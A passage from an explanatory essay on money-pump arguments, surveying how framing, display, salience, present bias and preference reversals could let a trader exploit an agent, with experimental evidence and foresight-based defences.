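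If the owner spends the 14 on something she enjoys in summer, she gets some benefit, however small, for the 86 she loses. She gains nothing from the trades if she keeps the money until winter, because she then has the same coat and 86 less.

Competition would help her in either case. If one trader can buy a coat for 14 and sell it for 100, another will offer 20, and a third will offer more. If storage and the traders' borrowing costs come to 5, rivals will push the spring price towards 95, and the owner will have a cheap loan.

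The two kinds of discounting lead to different choices if the owner considers the sale a month earlier. For the hyperbolic discounter, the 14 is then worth 14/2 = 7 and the repayment costs 100/10 = 10, so she would rather keep her coat. The exponential discounter still wants to sell. If both have already signed a contract for the spring sale and the later repurchase, the hyperbolic discounter will pay 1 to cancel it. When spring comes, she will want the loan again, and if she was too naive to expect this, the trader can charge her another 1 to restore the contract. She then has the deal she started with, minus 2, so this time the trader has pumped her.

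## The good within reach or on display wins

A trader who profits from present bias has to wait for time to pass and can't reverse it, but a seller can move goods into reach, display them or describe them, and then undo the change. If an agent prefers one good when it sees both on a shelf and the other when it reads about them in a list, the seller can repeatedly charge it to swap one for the other and back. The seller's potential profit per round depends on how much the context changes the agent's valuations. In experiments on real shoppers, having a good in front of them raised what they would pay by between 0 and about 60%.

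### Choice with frames

Economists usually assume that a choice depends only on the menu. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a frame, something the agent can observe that affects its choice but not what the options are worth. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot, an online shop's default option, and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. They write c(A, f) for the option the agent chooses from menu A in frame f.

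In many of Salant and Rubinstein's models, each frame has its own ranking of the options, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one. They call this a Salient Consideration function. It describes an agent whose winning goal depends on the context, because the winning goal determines the ranking. As long as the frame stays the same, so does the ranking, and nobody can pump the agent.

An agent with limited attention can make inconsistent choices even within one frame, where the amount of attention stays fixed. Suppose it looks only at the first two options in the order x, y, z, although it likes z best and x least. It chooses y from all three, but if x is removed, it notices z and chooses that. An adversary could charge it for swapping z for y while x is on the list, and for swapping back once x is gone, provided that the agent can overlook what it already holds.

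Some conditions that look like frames affect the value of the options. In Salant and Rubinstein's example, a matchmaker's best choice of husband depends on the bride, but she is part of the outcome and not a frame. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), who use a similar model in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest asking whether a condition would change if somebody else made the choice on the agent's behalf. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the car, but they treat the moment of choice as context because it belongs to the chooser. They treat hunger as a state that matters to the agent's welfare, not as context. So a change in hunger or thirst can justify a trade, but an agent that pays to trade away a kettle because the shop has dimmed the lights gains nothing.

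### Two kettles and two contexts

The simplest pump of this kind needs only two goods. Suppose an agent owns a plain kettle with scores of (2, 5) for looks and speed, and a seller has a copper one with scores of (4, 1). The agent knows both kettles well, so it learns nothing from seeing them again. It chooses by looks when the kettles are on a shelf in front of it, and by speed when it reads their names in a printed list. Each swap carries a fee that lowers both scores by 0.5.

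| Context | Winning goal | Swap | Holding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | plain kettle, (2, 5) |
| Shelf | looks | plain for copper | copper kettle, (3.5, 0.5) |
| List | speed | copper for plain | plain kettle, (1, 4) |

On the shelf, the swap raises the looks score from 2 to 3.5. On the list, the swap back raises the speed score from 0.5 to 4. The agent ends up with the kettle it started with and has lost 1 point on each goal. Its choices never cycle within either context, so the seller has to change the context between trades.

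To find the most that a seller can charge, let d be how much more the agent values the copper kettle than the plain one:

- On the shelf, d = 4 − 2 = 2, so the first fee must be less than 2.
- On the list, d = 1 − 5 = −4, so the second fee must be less than 4.

first fee + second fee < d(shelf) − d(list) = 6

So the fees for one lap can't exceed the amount by which context changes how much more the agent values one good than the other. Earlier fees cancel out, as they did in the three-goal cycle, so the formula limits the fees per lap but not the number of laps.

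The agent's favourite doesn't have to change. Suppose the list only weakened its preference, so that the agent still valued the copper kettle at 1 more than the plain one. The seller could charge almost 2 for the copper kettle on the shelf, then pay slightly more than 1 to get it back through the list. The profit would be almost 1, again the difference between the two values of d. A trader may be able to exploit anyone who values a good more in one context than in another, by selling it to them at the high valuation and buying it back at the low one.

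Giving the losing goal some weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent adds up its scores but counts looks three times as much as speed when it sees the shelf. It values the plain kettle at 11 and the copper one at 13. If it weights the goals equally when it reads the list, the totals are 7 and 5, so it will pay for both swaps. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar pattern that psychologists found in 2003. Drawing people's attention to an arbitrary number changed how they valued goods, although their choices were consistent for any given number.

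The seller has less freedom if the menu sets the context. *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2021) models an agent that uses one available option as a reference point, which determines how the agent judges the rest. For instance, the safest option might determine how cautious the agent is. Fees aside, a menu of the same two goods always has the same reference point, so the seller needs a third good to make the agent swap back.

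### Defaults, lists and advertisements

How much a seller can take depends on the frame. In Salant and Rubinstein's model of defaults, the agent adds a bonus to the value of the default option. Suppose two subscriptions are worth 5 and 6 to the agent and the bonus is 2. The agent has the first, and the seller announces that it will switch the agent to the second unless the agent objects. The agent accepts any fee up to 3, because 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, the value of keeping the first. The seller then makes the first subscription the default and can charge up to 1 for switching back. The two fees total up to 4, which is twice the bonus.

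The same bias protects the agent if the default is always whatever it already has. A new subscription must then beat the old one by more than 2 after the fee, and two subscriptions can't both beat each other by that much. A bias toward defaults therefore makes the agent easy or hard to exploit depending on who chooses the default.

An agent that takes the first satisfactory option on a list can lose only a limited amount. Suppose two goods are each worth 10 to it, and anything above 6 is satisfactory. A seller who charges 1 per swap can profit by repeatedly listing first whichever good the agent doesn't hold. Net of these charges, the agent's holding falls to 9, then 8, then 7. The next swap would leave it with 6, so it refuses.

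Salant and Rubinstein describe an agent that multiplies each option's value by the number of advertisements for it. With enough advertising, this agent will take any option that is still worth something after the fee, however little. They point out that an observer who saw the agent's choices but not the advertisements would learn nothing from those choices, because the agent might choose any option from any menu.

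### How much does display change the price?

The best-known measurement comes from *Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice* (Bushong, King and colleagues, 2010), in which hungry students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) bid for snacks. Some saw only each snack's name, some saw a high-resolution photograph, and some had the snack itself in front of them.

The bidding used a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. Each person states the most they would pay, and then the price is drawn at random. If the price is no higher than their bid, they buy at that price, and otherwise they buy nothing. The bid affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so they do best to bid the most they would really pay. Someone who would pay $1 might have to buy at $1.40 if they bid $1.50, or miss a chance to buy at 70 cents if they bid 50 cents.

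People bid 40 to 61% more for real items than for items shown as text or pictures, and the 61% was for snacks. To rule out smell as the cause, Bushong and colleagues repeated the experiment with trinkets from the college bookstore and found a difference of 41%. The trinkets were key chains, pens and baseball caps (Clabby, 2010, *Brains Like To Keep It Real*). According to Caltech, the researchers were surprised that photographs did no better than words.

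Bushong and colleagues then put the snacks behind a clear plexiglass barrier. People could see the food as well as before but couldn't reach it, and their bids fell to the level of bids for snacks shown only as text or pictures. The researchers concluded that an item within reach triggers an automatic urge to make contact with it, which raises its value. If so, a seller could switch the context by adding or removing a clear barrier.

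Later experiments found smaller effects. In *The real-exposure effect revisited*, Müller (2013) let people handle the goods and made their purchases binding. People bought more when they saw the real items, whether or not the items were appetising, but the effect was weaker for familiar items. Romero (2017), in *The real deal*, puts Müller's increase at 31% and criticises the original design. Bushong and colleagues tested the text and picture conditions in groups of 6 to 12 but the real-item condition one person at a time, which could have raised the bids for real items. They also didn't collect bids without the barrier from the people who saw food behind it, so those people may have wanted the snacks less anyway.

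Romero's own experiment controlled the conditions much more tightly. People sat at a window in front of a turntable and wore glasses that turned transparent for three seconds at a time. Through the window they saw either a snack on a plate or a photograph of it on a screen, matched for size, lighting and angle. Each person saw 60 snacks, half of them real. The 28 people in the analysis bid an average of $1.16 for snacks they saw in person and $1.09 for snacks they saw in photographs. Romero estimates the increase at 6.62%, and 20 of the 28 people bid more for the real snacks.

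Romero suggests that such closely matched pictures may have strongly reminded people of the real food, so the effect could be larger elsewhere. But this design is the more relevant one for a money pump, because Romero showed both kinds of display to the same people, as an adversary would have to.

Gross, Woelbert and Strobel (2015), in *The Fox and the Grapes*, found no overall difference between bids for snacks on the table and bids for snacks named on a screen, though with only 50 people, the true difference could have been as much as 50 euro cents either way. People bid about 10 cents less for food in front of them, down from €1.33, while wearing heavy wristbands that would have made it harder to reach. The wristbands made no significant difference when people saw only text. Nakajima and Mukai (2026), in *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world for eliciting consumer willingness*,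 found no significant difference between what 227 people would pay for cereals in virtual reality and in a real setting, but this may only mean that virtual reality resembles a real shelf more closely than a photograph does.

These estimates imply a limit on the adversary's profit. If people bid $1.09 for a snack when they see a picture of it, and having it within reach adds 61%, a trader who could sell it at the higher valuation and buy it back at the lower one would make up to 66 cents per lap. With Romero's averages, the profit would be at most 7 cents, hardly enough to justify the trader's time.

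### Would people sell it back cheaply?

Even those figures are right only if people would sell a good that is out of reach for the price they would have paid for it there. Bushong and colleagues measured only buying prices, so their experiment doesn't show that people sell a good cheaply once it is behind a barrier. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because owners usually ask more for a good than other people will pay, which is called the endowment effect. The pump fails if people ask more for a good out of reach than they would pay for it within reach.

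The closest evidence comes from *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* (Reb and Connolly, 2007), which separated owning a good from having it at hand. The researchers told some students in Singapore that they owned a chocolate bar or a mug, and told others that they could choose between the item and money. In each group, some students had the item with them and others had only seen one. Having the item at hand raised the average value students gave the chocolate from 1.35 to 1.72 Singapore dollars, and the mug from 3.00 to 3.84. Legal ownership had no significant effect.

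Reb and Connolly also asked mug owners for their lowest selling price and non-owners for their highest buying price. The adversary would sell to non-owners who had the mug at hand and buy from owners who didn't. If the groups were equal in size, the reported averages imply that these buyers would pay about 3.94 and these sellers would accept about 3.60.

| | Mug at hand | Mug not at hand |
|---|---|---|
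| Owners' selling price | 4.08 | about 3.60 |
| Non-owners' buying price | about 3.94 | 2.76 |

That leaves the adversary 0.34 Singapore dollars per lap, or about 20 US cents at the time. The margin is fragile because each figure comes from different people, and Reb and Connolly didn't test this difference. The owners without a mug at hand had also never held theirs, whereas someone who has just bought a mug and then put it away may still feel attached to it and ask for more.

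Studies of touch give some support to both halves of the pump. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd (2025), in *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More*, found that buyers would pay more for a pen with a soft grip if they could touch it. They also describe an earlier experiment by Joann Peck and Suzanne Shu in which some people could touch a metal slinky and others got it in its box. Touch made more difference to sellers than to buyers, so keeping a good in its box may lower its owner's asking price. But no one in these experiments tried to buy a good back from someone who had just paid extra for it.

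### If the agent expects the switch

Foresight defeats the kettle pump, just as it stopped the present-biased agent from paying for a swap that it would reverse. An agent that knows it will see the list after the shelf compares keeping its plain kettle with ending up with the same kettle after paying two fees. The fees lower both scores, so refusing is better whether the agent judges by looks or by speed. The agent doesn't have to resist the copper kettle's appeal, because it knows it wouldn't keep that kettle.

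An agent that suspects a second offer is coming may still accept the first. Suppose looks are the ruling goal and the agent thinks the seller will make the second offer with probability p. Accepting the first offer gives an expected looks score of 3.5(1 − p) + 1p, and refusing gives 2. The agent accepts if p is below 0.6, so a seller who seems unlikely to return can still start the pump.

It also has to predict its own valuations correctly, which people find difficult. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd describe a 1995 study in which George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler asked people to imagine owning a mug and predict their selling price. When the same people received a mug, they asked for substantially more. An agent that does foresee a harmful context might pay in advance to avoid it, so an adversary could also sell it a way out.

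Another defence needs no knowledge of later offers. Bernheim and Rangel consider a planner who chooses on someone's behalf and ranks one option above another only if the person would never, in any context, choose the second when the first was available. They prove that nobody can turn this planner into a money pump. An agent could follow the same rule and pay for a swap only if it would want the new good in every context. It would then keep its plain kettle, because it would never choose the copper one for speed. But it would need to know how it would choose in other contexts, and it would have to turn down many goods it currently wants.

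### What the adversary needs

To pump such an agent, a trader must first be able to control the context, or at least predict it. Small changes may be enough. *Eat Me If You Can* reports that people eat more of a food when it is 20 cm away than when it is 70 or 140 cm away. A shop can arrange its own shelves but not its customers' homes, though it may not need to for the second trade, because the effect of the display could fade by itself. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, argue that a seller's frame probably makes a product more attractive only temporarily, since buyers encounter it only at the point of sale. The seller would still have to reach the customer at home with an offer to buy the product back.

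The adversary also needs repeated access to the agent. A seller who meets a customer once can overcharge them but can't complete a lap of the pump, which takes two trades. The good has to last until the second offer, so kettles and mugs work better than snacks, which the buyer may eat first. The adversary must also have no rivals, since competition would drive down the fees here too.

Finally, the pump keeps working only if the agent doesn't learn. The agent might notice that it has the same kettle and less money, and refuse the next offer. Even if it didn't, its valuations might become steadier, because Müller found a weaker effect for familiar items and the kettle becomes more familiar with each purchase. If each lap halved the effect of the context, all the laps together would yield less than twice the most that the first could yield.

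## The attribute with a noticeable difference wins

The kettle seller had to change the display between trades. A trader doesn't need to do this with some agents, because the pair of options on offer determines which goal they follow. A shopper might choose by quality when one product is clearly better, and by price when the two are about equally good. This sensible-sounding rule can make the shopper's choices cycle, and a trader can then pump the shopper with three ordinary products. In experiments designed to detect this pattern, a sizeable minority of people show it. There is very little evidence that anyone has lost much money this way.

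### How small differences add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same, but it also treats nearly equal values as equal. Tversky's example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by three points or less, the employer regards them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one.

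Suppose a shopper scores three pairs of headphones for quality and cheapness. X is (1, 3), Y is (2, 2) and Z is (3, 1). Between any two pairs, the shopper picks the one with higher quality if their quality scores differ by 2 or more, and the cheaper one otherwise.

- X beats Y, because their quality differs by only 1 and X is cheaper.
- Y beats Z for the same reason.
- Z beats X, because their quality differs by 2.

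A trader can exploit this cycle if the shopper starts with Z. The trader charges a fee for each swap, which lowers the headphones' cheapness score by 0.1 but doesn't change their quality.

| Swap | Quality | Cheapness, after fees | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z for Y | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1.9 | cheapness |
| Y for X | 2 → 1 | 1.9 → 2.8 | cheapness |
| X for Z | 1 → 3 | 2.8 → 0.7 | quality |

The shopper ends up with (3, 0.7) instead of (3, 1), and the trader can start again. Each of the first two fees must be less than 1, or the swap would no longer save the shopper anything. The third fee has no limit, because the shopper ignores cheapness once quality determines the choice, and would accept the last swap even if the fee took 50 off the cheapness score.

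The shopper can be pumped because of the threshold. If every difference in quality counted, the shopper would rank all headphones by quality and prefer the cheaper pair only when quality was equal. That ranking would be fixed, so nobody could pump the shopper, although a seller could still charge any price for a slight improvement.

Things also go wrong if price comes first. Tversky imagines a man who means to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. So do another $47 for a radio and $64 for power brakes. The man ends up with every accessory and a price of $2,593, and may then decide that he would rather have the simple car.

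Tversky stops there, but a dealer could go further. Suppose the man ignores price differences of up to $100, and the dealer offers him $101 to give the accessories back. That saving is big enough to notice, so price decides and he accepts. He then has the simple car and has paid $2,492 for it, $403 more than if he had refused the accessories.

### Cycles without a threshold

It might seem that the shopper would be safe if no difference were too small to count. But Tversky shows that cycles can occur even when every attribute counts in every choice. In his additive difference model, the agent compares two options one attribute at a time. It turns each difference dᵢ into an advantage or disadvantage φᵢ(dᵢ), then adds these up and chooses the first option if

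φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … > 0

Suppose a difference in quality counts as the square of its size, and a difference in cheapness counts as 1.5 times its size. X still beats Y, because X's advantage of 1.5 in cheapness outweighs Y's advantage of 1 in quality. Y beats Z by the same margin. Between X and Z, the difference in quality counts as 4 and the difference in cheapness as only 3, so Z beats X and the preferences form a cycle again.

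This shopper is much less exposed than the one with the threshold, because price always carries some weight. In the two swaps that save money, each fee must be less than 1/3, since 1.5 × (1 − fee) has to exceed 1. In the last swap, the fee must be less than 2/3, since 4 has to exceed 1.5 × (2 + fee). The trader can therefore take less than 4/3 per lap.

Tversky proves exactly when such an agent avoids cycles, assuming that each φ is continuous, rises with the difference, and treats an advantage and an equal disadvantage symmetrically. With three or more attributes, every φ must be a straight line, so the agent adds up its scores with fixed weights. With two attributes, the two functions need only have the same shape, so that rescaling the differences in one turns it into the other. Here, one function is a square and the other a line, so they don't meet this condition. The theorem also fits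 the stake rule, which single offers could pump with three goals but not with two.

### When the menu sets the weights

In these examples, the two options under comparison determine what matters. In salience theory, the whole menu does. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, propose that an attribute of a product stands out when it is far from the average on the menu, relative to its size. One measure they use is

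salience = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the product's own quality or price and ā is the average. The shopper gives full weight to the attribute that stands out more and a reduced weight to the other.

A shop sells two wines. The cheap one costs $10 and its quality is worth $20, while the better one costs $20 and its quality is worth $30. The less salient attribute gets a reduced weight of ½. The better wine's quality has a salience of 5/55, or 0.09, and its price has a salience of 5/35, or 0.14. Price stands out more, so the shopper values the better wine at ½ × 30 − 20 = −5. Price also stands out more for the cheap wine, so the shopper values it at ½ × 20 − 10 = 0 and buys it instead.

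Now the shop adds a third wine, no better than the second but priced at $30. The average price becomes $20, which is what the second wine costs, so that wine's quality now stands out instead of its price. Its value rises to 30 − ½ × 20 = 20.

| Menu | Cheap wine | Better wine | Overpriced wine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wines | 0 | −5 | not offered | cheap wine |
| Three wines | 0 | 20 | −15 | better wine |

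A shop could turn this into a money pump by charging $1 per swap. A customer who has bought the cheap wine pays $11 to upgrade while the overpriced bottle is on the shelf. The shop then removes that bottle, and the customer swaps the better wine back for the cheap one and a $9 refund. The customer has now spent $12 on the cheap wine instead of $10.

The pump may stop after a few laps if the customer treats everything spent so far as the price of the wine. Each lap then makes prices look higher, so a $9 saving stands out less. After three laps the cheap wine has cost $16. The customer upgrades a fourth time, to a total of $27, and then keeps the better wine because price no longer stands out more than quality. If the customer forgets about past fees, this effect doesn't occur and the pump can keep running.

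### How often do people cycle?

Tversky set out to find people who follow a semiorder, using five gambles. Each offered a single prize with some probability and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

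The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. A difference of 1/24 was hard to see, so Tversky expected some people to ignore it and choose the bigger prize. The difference in the chance of winning between a and e was obvious.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, playing one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end of each session. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight had cycles of this kind in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of the six statistically significant.

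None of this was obvious to the students. One explained that he chose the gamble with the higher prize when the odds were close, and the gamble with the better odds otherwise. When asked whether this could make his choices inconsistent, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

A second experiment asked 36 undergraduates to choose between college applicants based on scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky picked 15 of the students and estimated from their early choices how large a difference in ability each student ignored. He then designed applicants around those thresholds. About 31% of the possible triples of applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% expected from people with consistent preferences and some random variation.

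The cycles depended heavily on the choice of options. When 36 other students saw the original gambles, 13 met Tversky's criterion for a cycle, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the odds. So a trader would need to know roughly where a customer's threshold lies.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that majority choices can cycle even if the person's preferences never do. They describe a professor who teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, and always prefers to meet a student at the nearest of three places. Her rankings are ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although her ranking on any given day is consistent.

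They therefore propose a different test. Whenever someone ranks x above y and y above z, a consistent ranking must also put x above z. So the three probabilities have to satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Tversky's student who chose a over b 75% of the time does not quite pass. He chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85%, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, but he did so only 15% of the time. But with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily explain the gap.

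Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 datasets in which each participant had chosen once from each pair, and found only four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that, by the same test, shifting but consistent rankings could explain the choices of at least six of Tversky's eight students.

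Ranyard and colleagues then reanalyzed Tversky's gamble experiment and four replications, which had 116 participants in all. They had usable data for 90, because two of the studies had dropped people who showed no early signs of cycling. For 41 people, the evidence strongly supported a model in which majority choices cycle. For 27, it strongly supported a model that also violates the stricter inequality, which no mixture of consistent rankings could do.

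In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues could also predict from one set of a person's choices whether another set would cycle. They found strong support for cycles in 20 of the 29 people they predicted would cycle, but in only five of the other 31. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, and a trader could use the same method to select customers.

Researchers disagree about whether the replications succeeded. *Risky decision making* lists several attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern, and Ranyard and colleagues found the least cycling in the study by Regenwetter and colleagues. The safest conclusion is that a minority of people cycle when a researcher chooses the options carefully.

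The additive difference model was the better fit for 31 of the 41 people who seemed to cycle, and a strict threshold for only four. So most of these people probably gave small differences little weight rather than ignoring them, which would limit the fees a trader could charge. Nobody knows how large those fees could be. Tversky made the students choose one gamble from each pair, even if they hardly cared which, and didn't ask what they would pay to swap.

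A trader can also profit without a real cycle, though a real cycle makes it faster. Suppose somebody holds an unplayed ticket for gamble a, and their ranking of a and b changes from week to week for no particular reason. A trader who always offers to swap the two for a small fee will collect the fee each time the ranking changes. Once the ranking changes back, the person has the same ticket and less money, even though their preferences were consistent at every moment.

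### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The question a trader asks can also decide which attribute wins. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a smaller chance of a large prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

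Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, but not far enough. The size of the prize therefore matters most when they name a price, while the chance of winning matters more when they choose between bets.

In an interview after one experiment, Lichtenstein showed a student how many points a person could lose this way. Bet A gave an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. On average the two are worth almost the same, about 385 and 386 points. The student had chosen B all three times, but priced A at 550 and B at 400.

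Lichtenstein talked him through three trades:

1. He buys A from her for 550 points.
2. He swaps A for B, which he prefers.
3. He sells B back to her for 401 points, slightly more than his own price for it.

He now had no bet and had lost 149 points. "I'm losing money," he remarked before she had finished, and he soon saw that she could repeat the trades indefinitely. But he couldn't decide which answer to change. He still didn't think A was worth less than 400, and he would still have been happier playing B.

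Other researchers put people through such trades. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage*, found that this narrowed the gaps between prices and choices, but reversals remained common. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded against the same reversal repeatedly, and it disappeared after about three rounds. A trader who has only three rounds before the customer catches on needs a large profit per round to make the scheme worthwhile.

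Repeated auctions can have a similar effect. When people bid against each other for the bets and saw the results immediately, reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices. Five rounds of stating prices without rival bidders did not produce the same result, so practice without a market doesn't seem to be enough.

A trader also has to ask for the price in the right form. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, reproduced the usual reversals when people valued bets in money. When people instead stated their valuations as a chance of winning, the conflict with their direct choices disappeared. With delayed payments, people put a higher cash value on the payment with the longer delay but chose the one with the shorter delay, and this conflict also disappeared when they stated values as lengths of time.

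Shubatt and Yang attribute the reversals to the difficulty of comparing unlike things. A risky bet is hard to compare with a certain sum, so people's valuations move toward the middle of the range of prices they see. That fits the student's trouble deciding what was wrong with his 550 points. If they are right, asking the question better can remove the pump without painful lessons.

### A money pump in the shopping basket

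Economists have also looked for possible pumps in ordinary purchases. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed the money pump index, which measures how much a trader could have earned from a shopper's inconsistent choices, as a share of the shopper's spending.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a simple example of the trades involved, with two goods here called bread and milk.

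| | Bread price | Milk price | Shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 bread, 2 milk | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 bread, 1 milk | $5 | $4 |

The shopper buys more of whichever good is more expensive. The other basket was cheaper each week, so the shopper seems to prefer a different basket each time. A trader who foresaw this could sell the shopper the chosen basket each week for $5 and buy the other one for $4. After two weeks the trader has bought and sold the same goods and is $2 richer. The shopper spent $10, so the index is 20%.

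For a longer cycle of baskets, the calculation is the same:

index = (total cost of the baskets bought − total cost of buying the next basket in the cycle each time) / total cost of the baskets bought

The index counts only cycles in which the shopper could have afforded the next basket at every step. If a shopper has several such cycles, the index averages the cycles' scores.

That average is hard to compute because the number of possible cycles grows quickly with the number of baskets. With 25 baskets, there are about 1.18 trillion cycles of length ten alone. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the average by sampling. The method puts a shopper's baskets in random order, takes every run of neighbouring baskets and closes it into a cycle. It also checks every pair. Short cycles turn up in more of these random orders than long ones, so Kader weights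 each cycle to correct for this. The result approaches the exact index as more random orders are averaged.

Kader applied this to the grocery purchases of 494 households, covering 375 goods. The purchases of 396 households contained at least one cycle, and their average index was 6.07%. For one household it was almost 28%. The older method, which looked only at cycles of up to four baskets, gives 6.10%, so including longer cycles makes little difference to the average.

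These figures describe a hypothetical trader's profit. To make it, the trader would have had to know what each household was going to buy, trade at shop prices and store the groceries at no cost. The 6% is a share of the money spent on the baskets in the cycles.

Lanier and colleagues give the number a meaning that doesn't depend on a trader. They let the trader rearrange all of a shopper's purchases, not just one cycle, and prove that the largest possible profit equals the smallest amount the shopper can have wasted, whatever stable tastes the shopper has. In the example, the shopper could have bought the same two baskets for $8 in the opposite order. They also show that, over a long period, a trader would only need to know how often each set of prices and each basket comes up, and wouldn't need to predict each purchase.

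A high index doesn't prove that a shopper's goals depend on context. Lanier and colleagues point out that shoppers who rely on outdated prices would waste money in the same way. The household might also have had guests in week 2 who ate a lot of bread, in which case its needs changed and it wasted nothing.

### Has anyone lost money this way?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that people lose out because of inconsistencies of this kind, and found very little. The clearest losses occur in laboratory experiments where researchers set up the trades, and people in those experiments tend to change their answers after a few rounds.

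Tversky's account of everyday decisions suggests why real cases are rare. Most people choose in sequence. They pick y over x, then z over y, and settle on z without comparing it with x, which may no longer be available. The car buyer has paid for accessories that he might not have wanted as a package, but nobody offers to take them back, so the third trade that would complete the pump doesn't happen.

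Tversky also defends the shortcut of comparing options one attribute at a time, because it is easier than working out what each option is worth overall and usually leads to a good choice. People who rely on it assume that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods." His experiments were designed to do so, and a trader could design offers that do the same.

Sellers may have easier ways to exploit the same weakness. In a model by Shubatt and Yang, competing firms sell products of equal value and choose how to divide that value among features. When their costs are similar, the firms choose to make their products hard to compare, which lets them all charge more. Customers overpay once for a product they keep, and no firm has to buy anything back.

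## The agent that foresees the later offers

Most of the pumps described so far fail if the agent knows which offers are coming. But an adversary can build others that work on a foresighted agent. Some work only because the agent is foresighted, since it will pay to avoid a choice it knows it would otherwise make. These pumps don't require a cycle, so they can also work on agents whose ranking is consistent at every moment.

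The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who sees what is coming "need not act as if he wore blinders" and can refuse to trade. The three-goal agent that follows the largest stake supports his argument. It will pay 0.1 to go from A = (0, 1, 3) to B = (3, 0, 1), from B to C = (1, 3, 0), or from C back to A. But if it knows that the adversary will make these three offers in order and leave at the first refusal, it stops at B after one fee, as the dean's candidate did.

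In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz proves that this protection extends to cycles of any length and any number of laps. The proof depends on the adversary leaving after a refusal, which means the agent can always keep what it has by refusing. The agent also predicts correctly where a first swap will lead, so it makes that swap only if it prefers the final result to what it has.

### An adversary who keeps asking

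Rabinowicz found a way around this in 1997. The adversary makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer the agent refuses, so the result depends only on how many swaps the agent makes.

| Swaps made | Final outcome | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | (0, 1, 3) |
| One | B, one fee paid | (2.9, −0.1, 0.9) |
| Two | C, two fees paid | (0.8, 2.8, −0.2) |
| Three | A, three fees paid | (−0.3, 0.7, 2.7) |

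The agent prefers each row of the table to the one above it. It will accept the last offer whatever it holds, because nothing comes afterwards. It knows this at the second offer, so it accepts that too, since refusing would only mean one swap fewer and an outcome one row higher. At the first offer, it expects to accept both of the others, so it is choosing between three swaps and two, and it prefers three. It ends up with A and has paid three fees, just like a naive agent.

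Refusing all three offers would leave the agent with A for free, but it knows that it won't refuse them all, so it doesn't count on that result.

Rabinowicz extends the argument to any number of offers, as long as the fees already paid never change which outcome the agent prefers. The three-goal agent meets this condition because past fees cancel out when it compares outcomes. If the adversary announced 300 offers, the agent would accept every one and lose 30 points on each goal.

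### Can an agent trust itself after a mistake?

This pump relies on a disputed feature of backward induction. The agent has to predict what it would do after every possible choice, including choices it would make only by mistake. If accepting the first offer is rational, an agent that refused it would have evidence that it sometimes acts irrationally, and might no longer expect to choose well afterwards.

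*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose the agent believes that accepting the first offer would be a mistake, and that after this mistake it would wrongly refuse the other two offers and be left with B. It also believes that if it refuses the first offer, it will accept the other two and get C. Since it prefers C to B, it refuses. Accepting the first offer really would have been a mistake, so the agent's beliefs are consistent with each other. The adversary gets two fees but has to hand over C.

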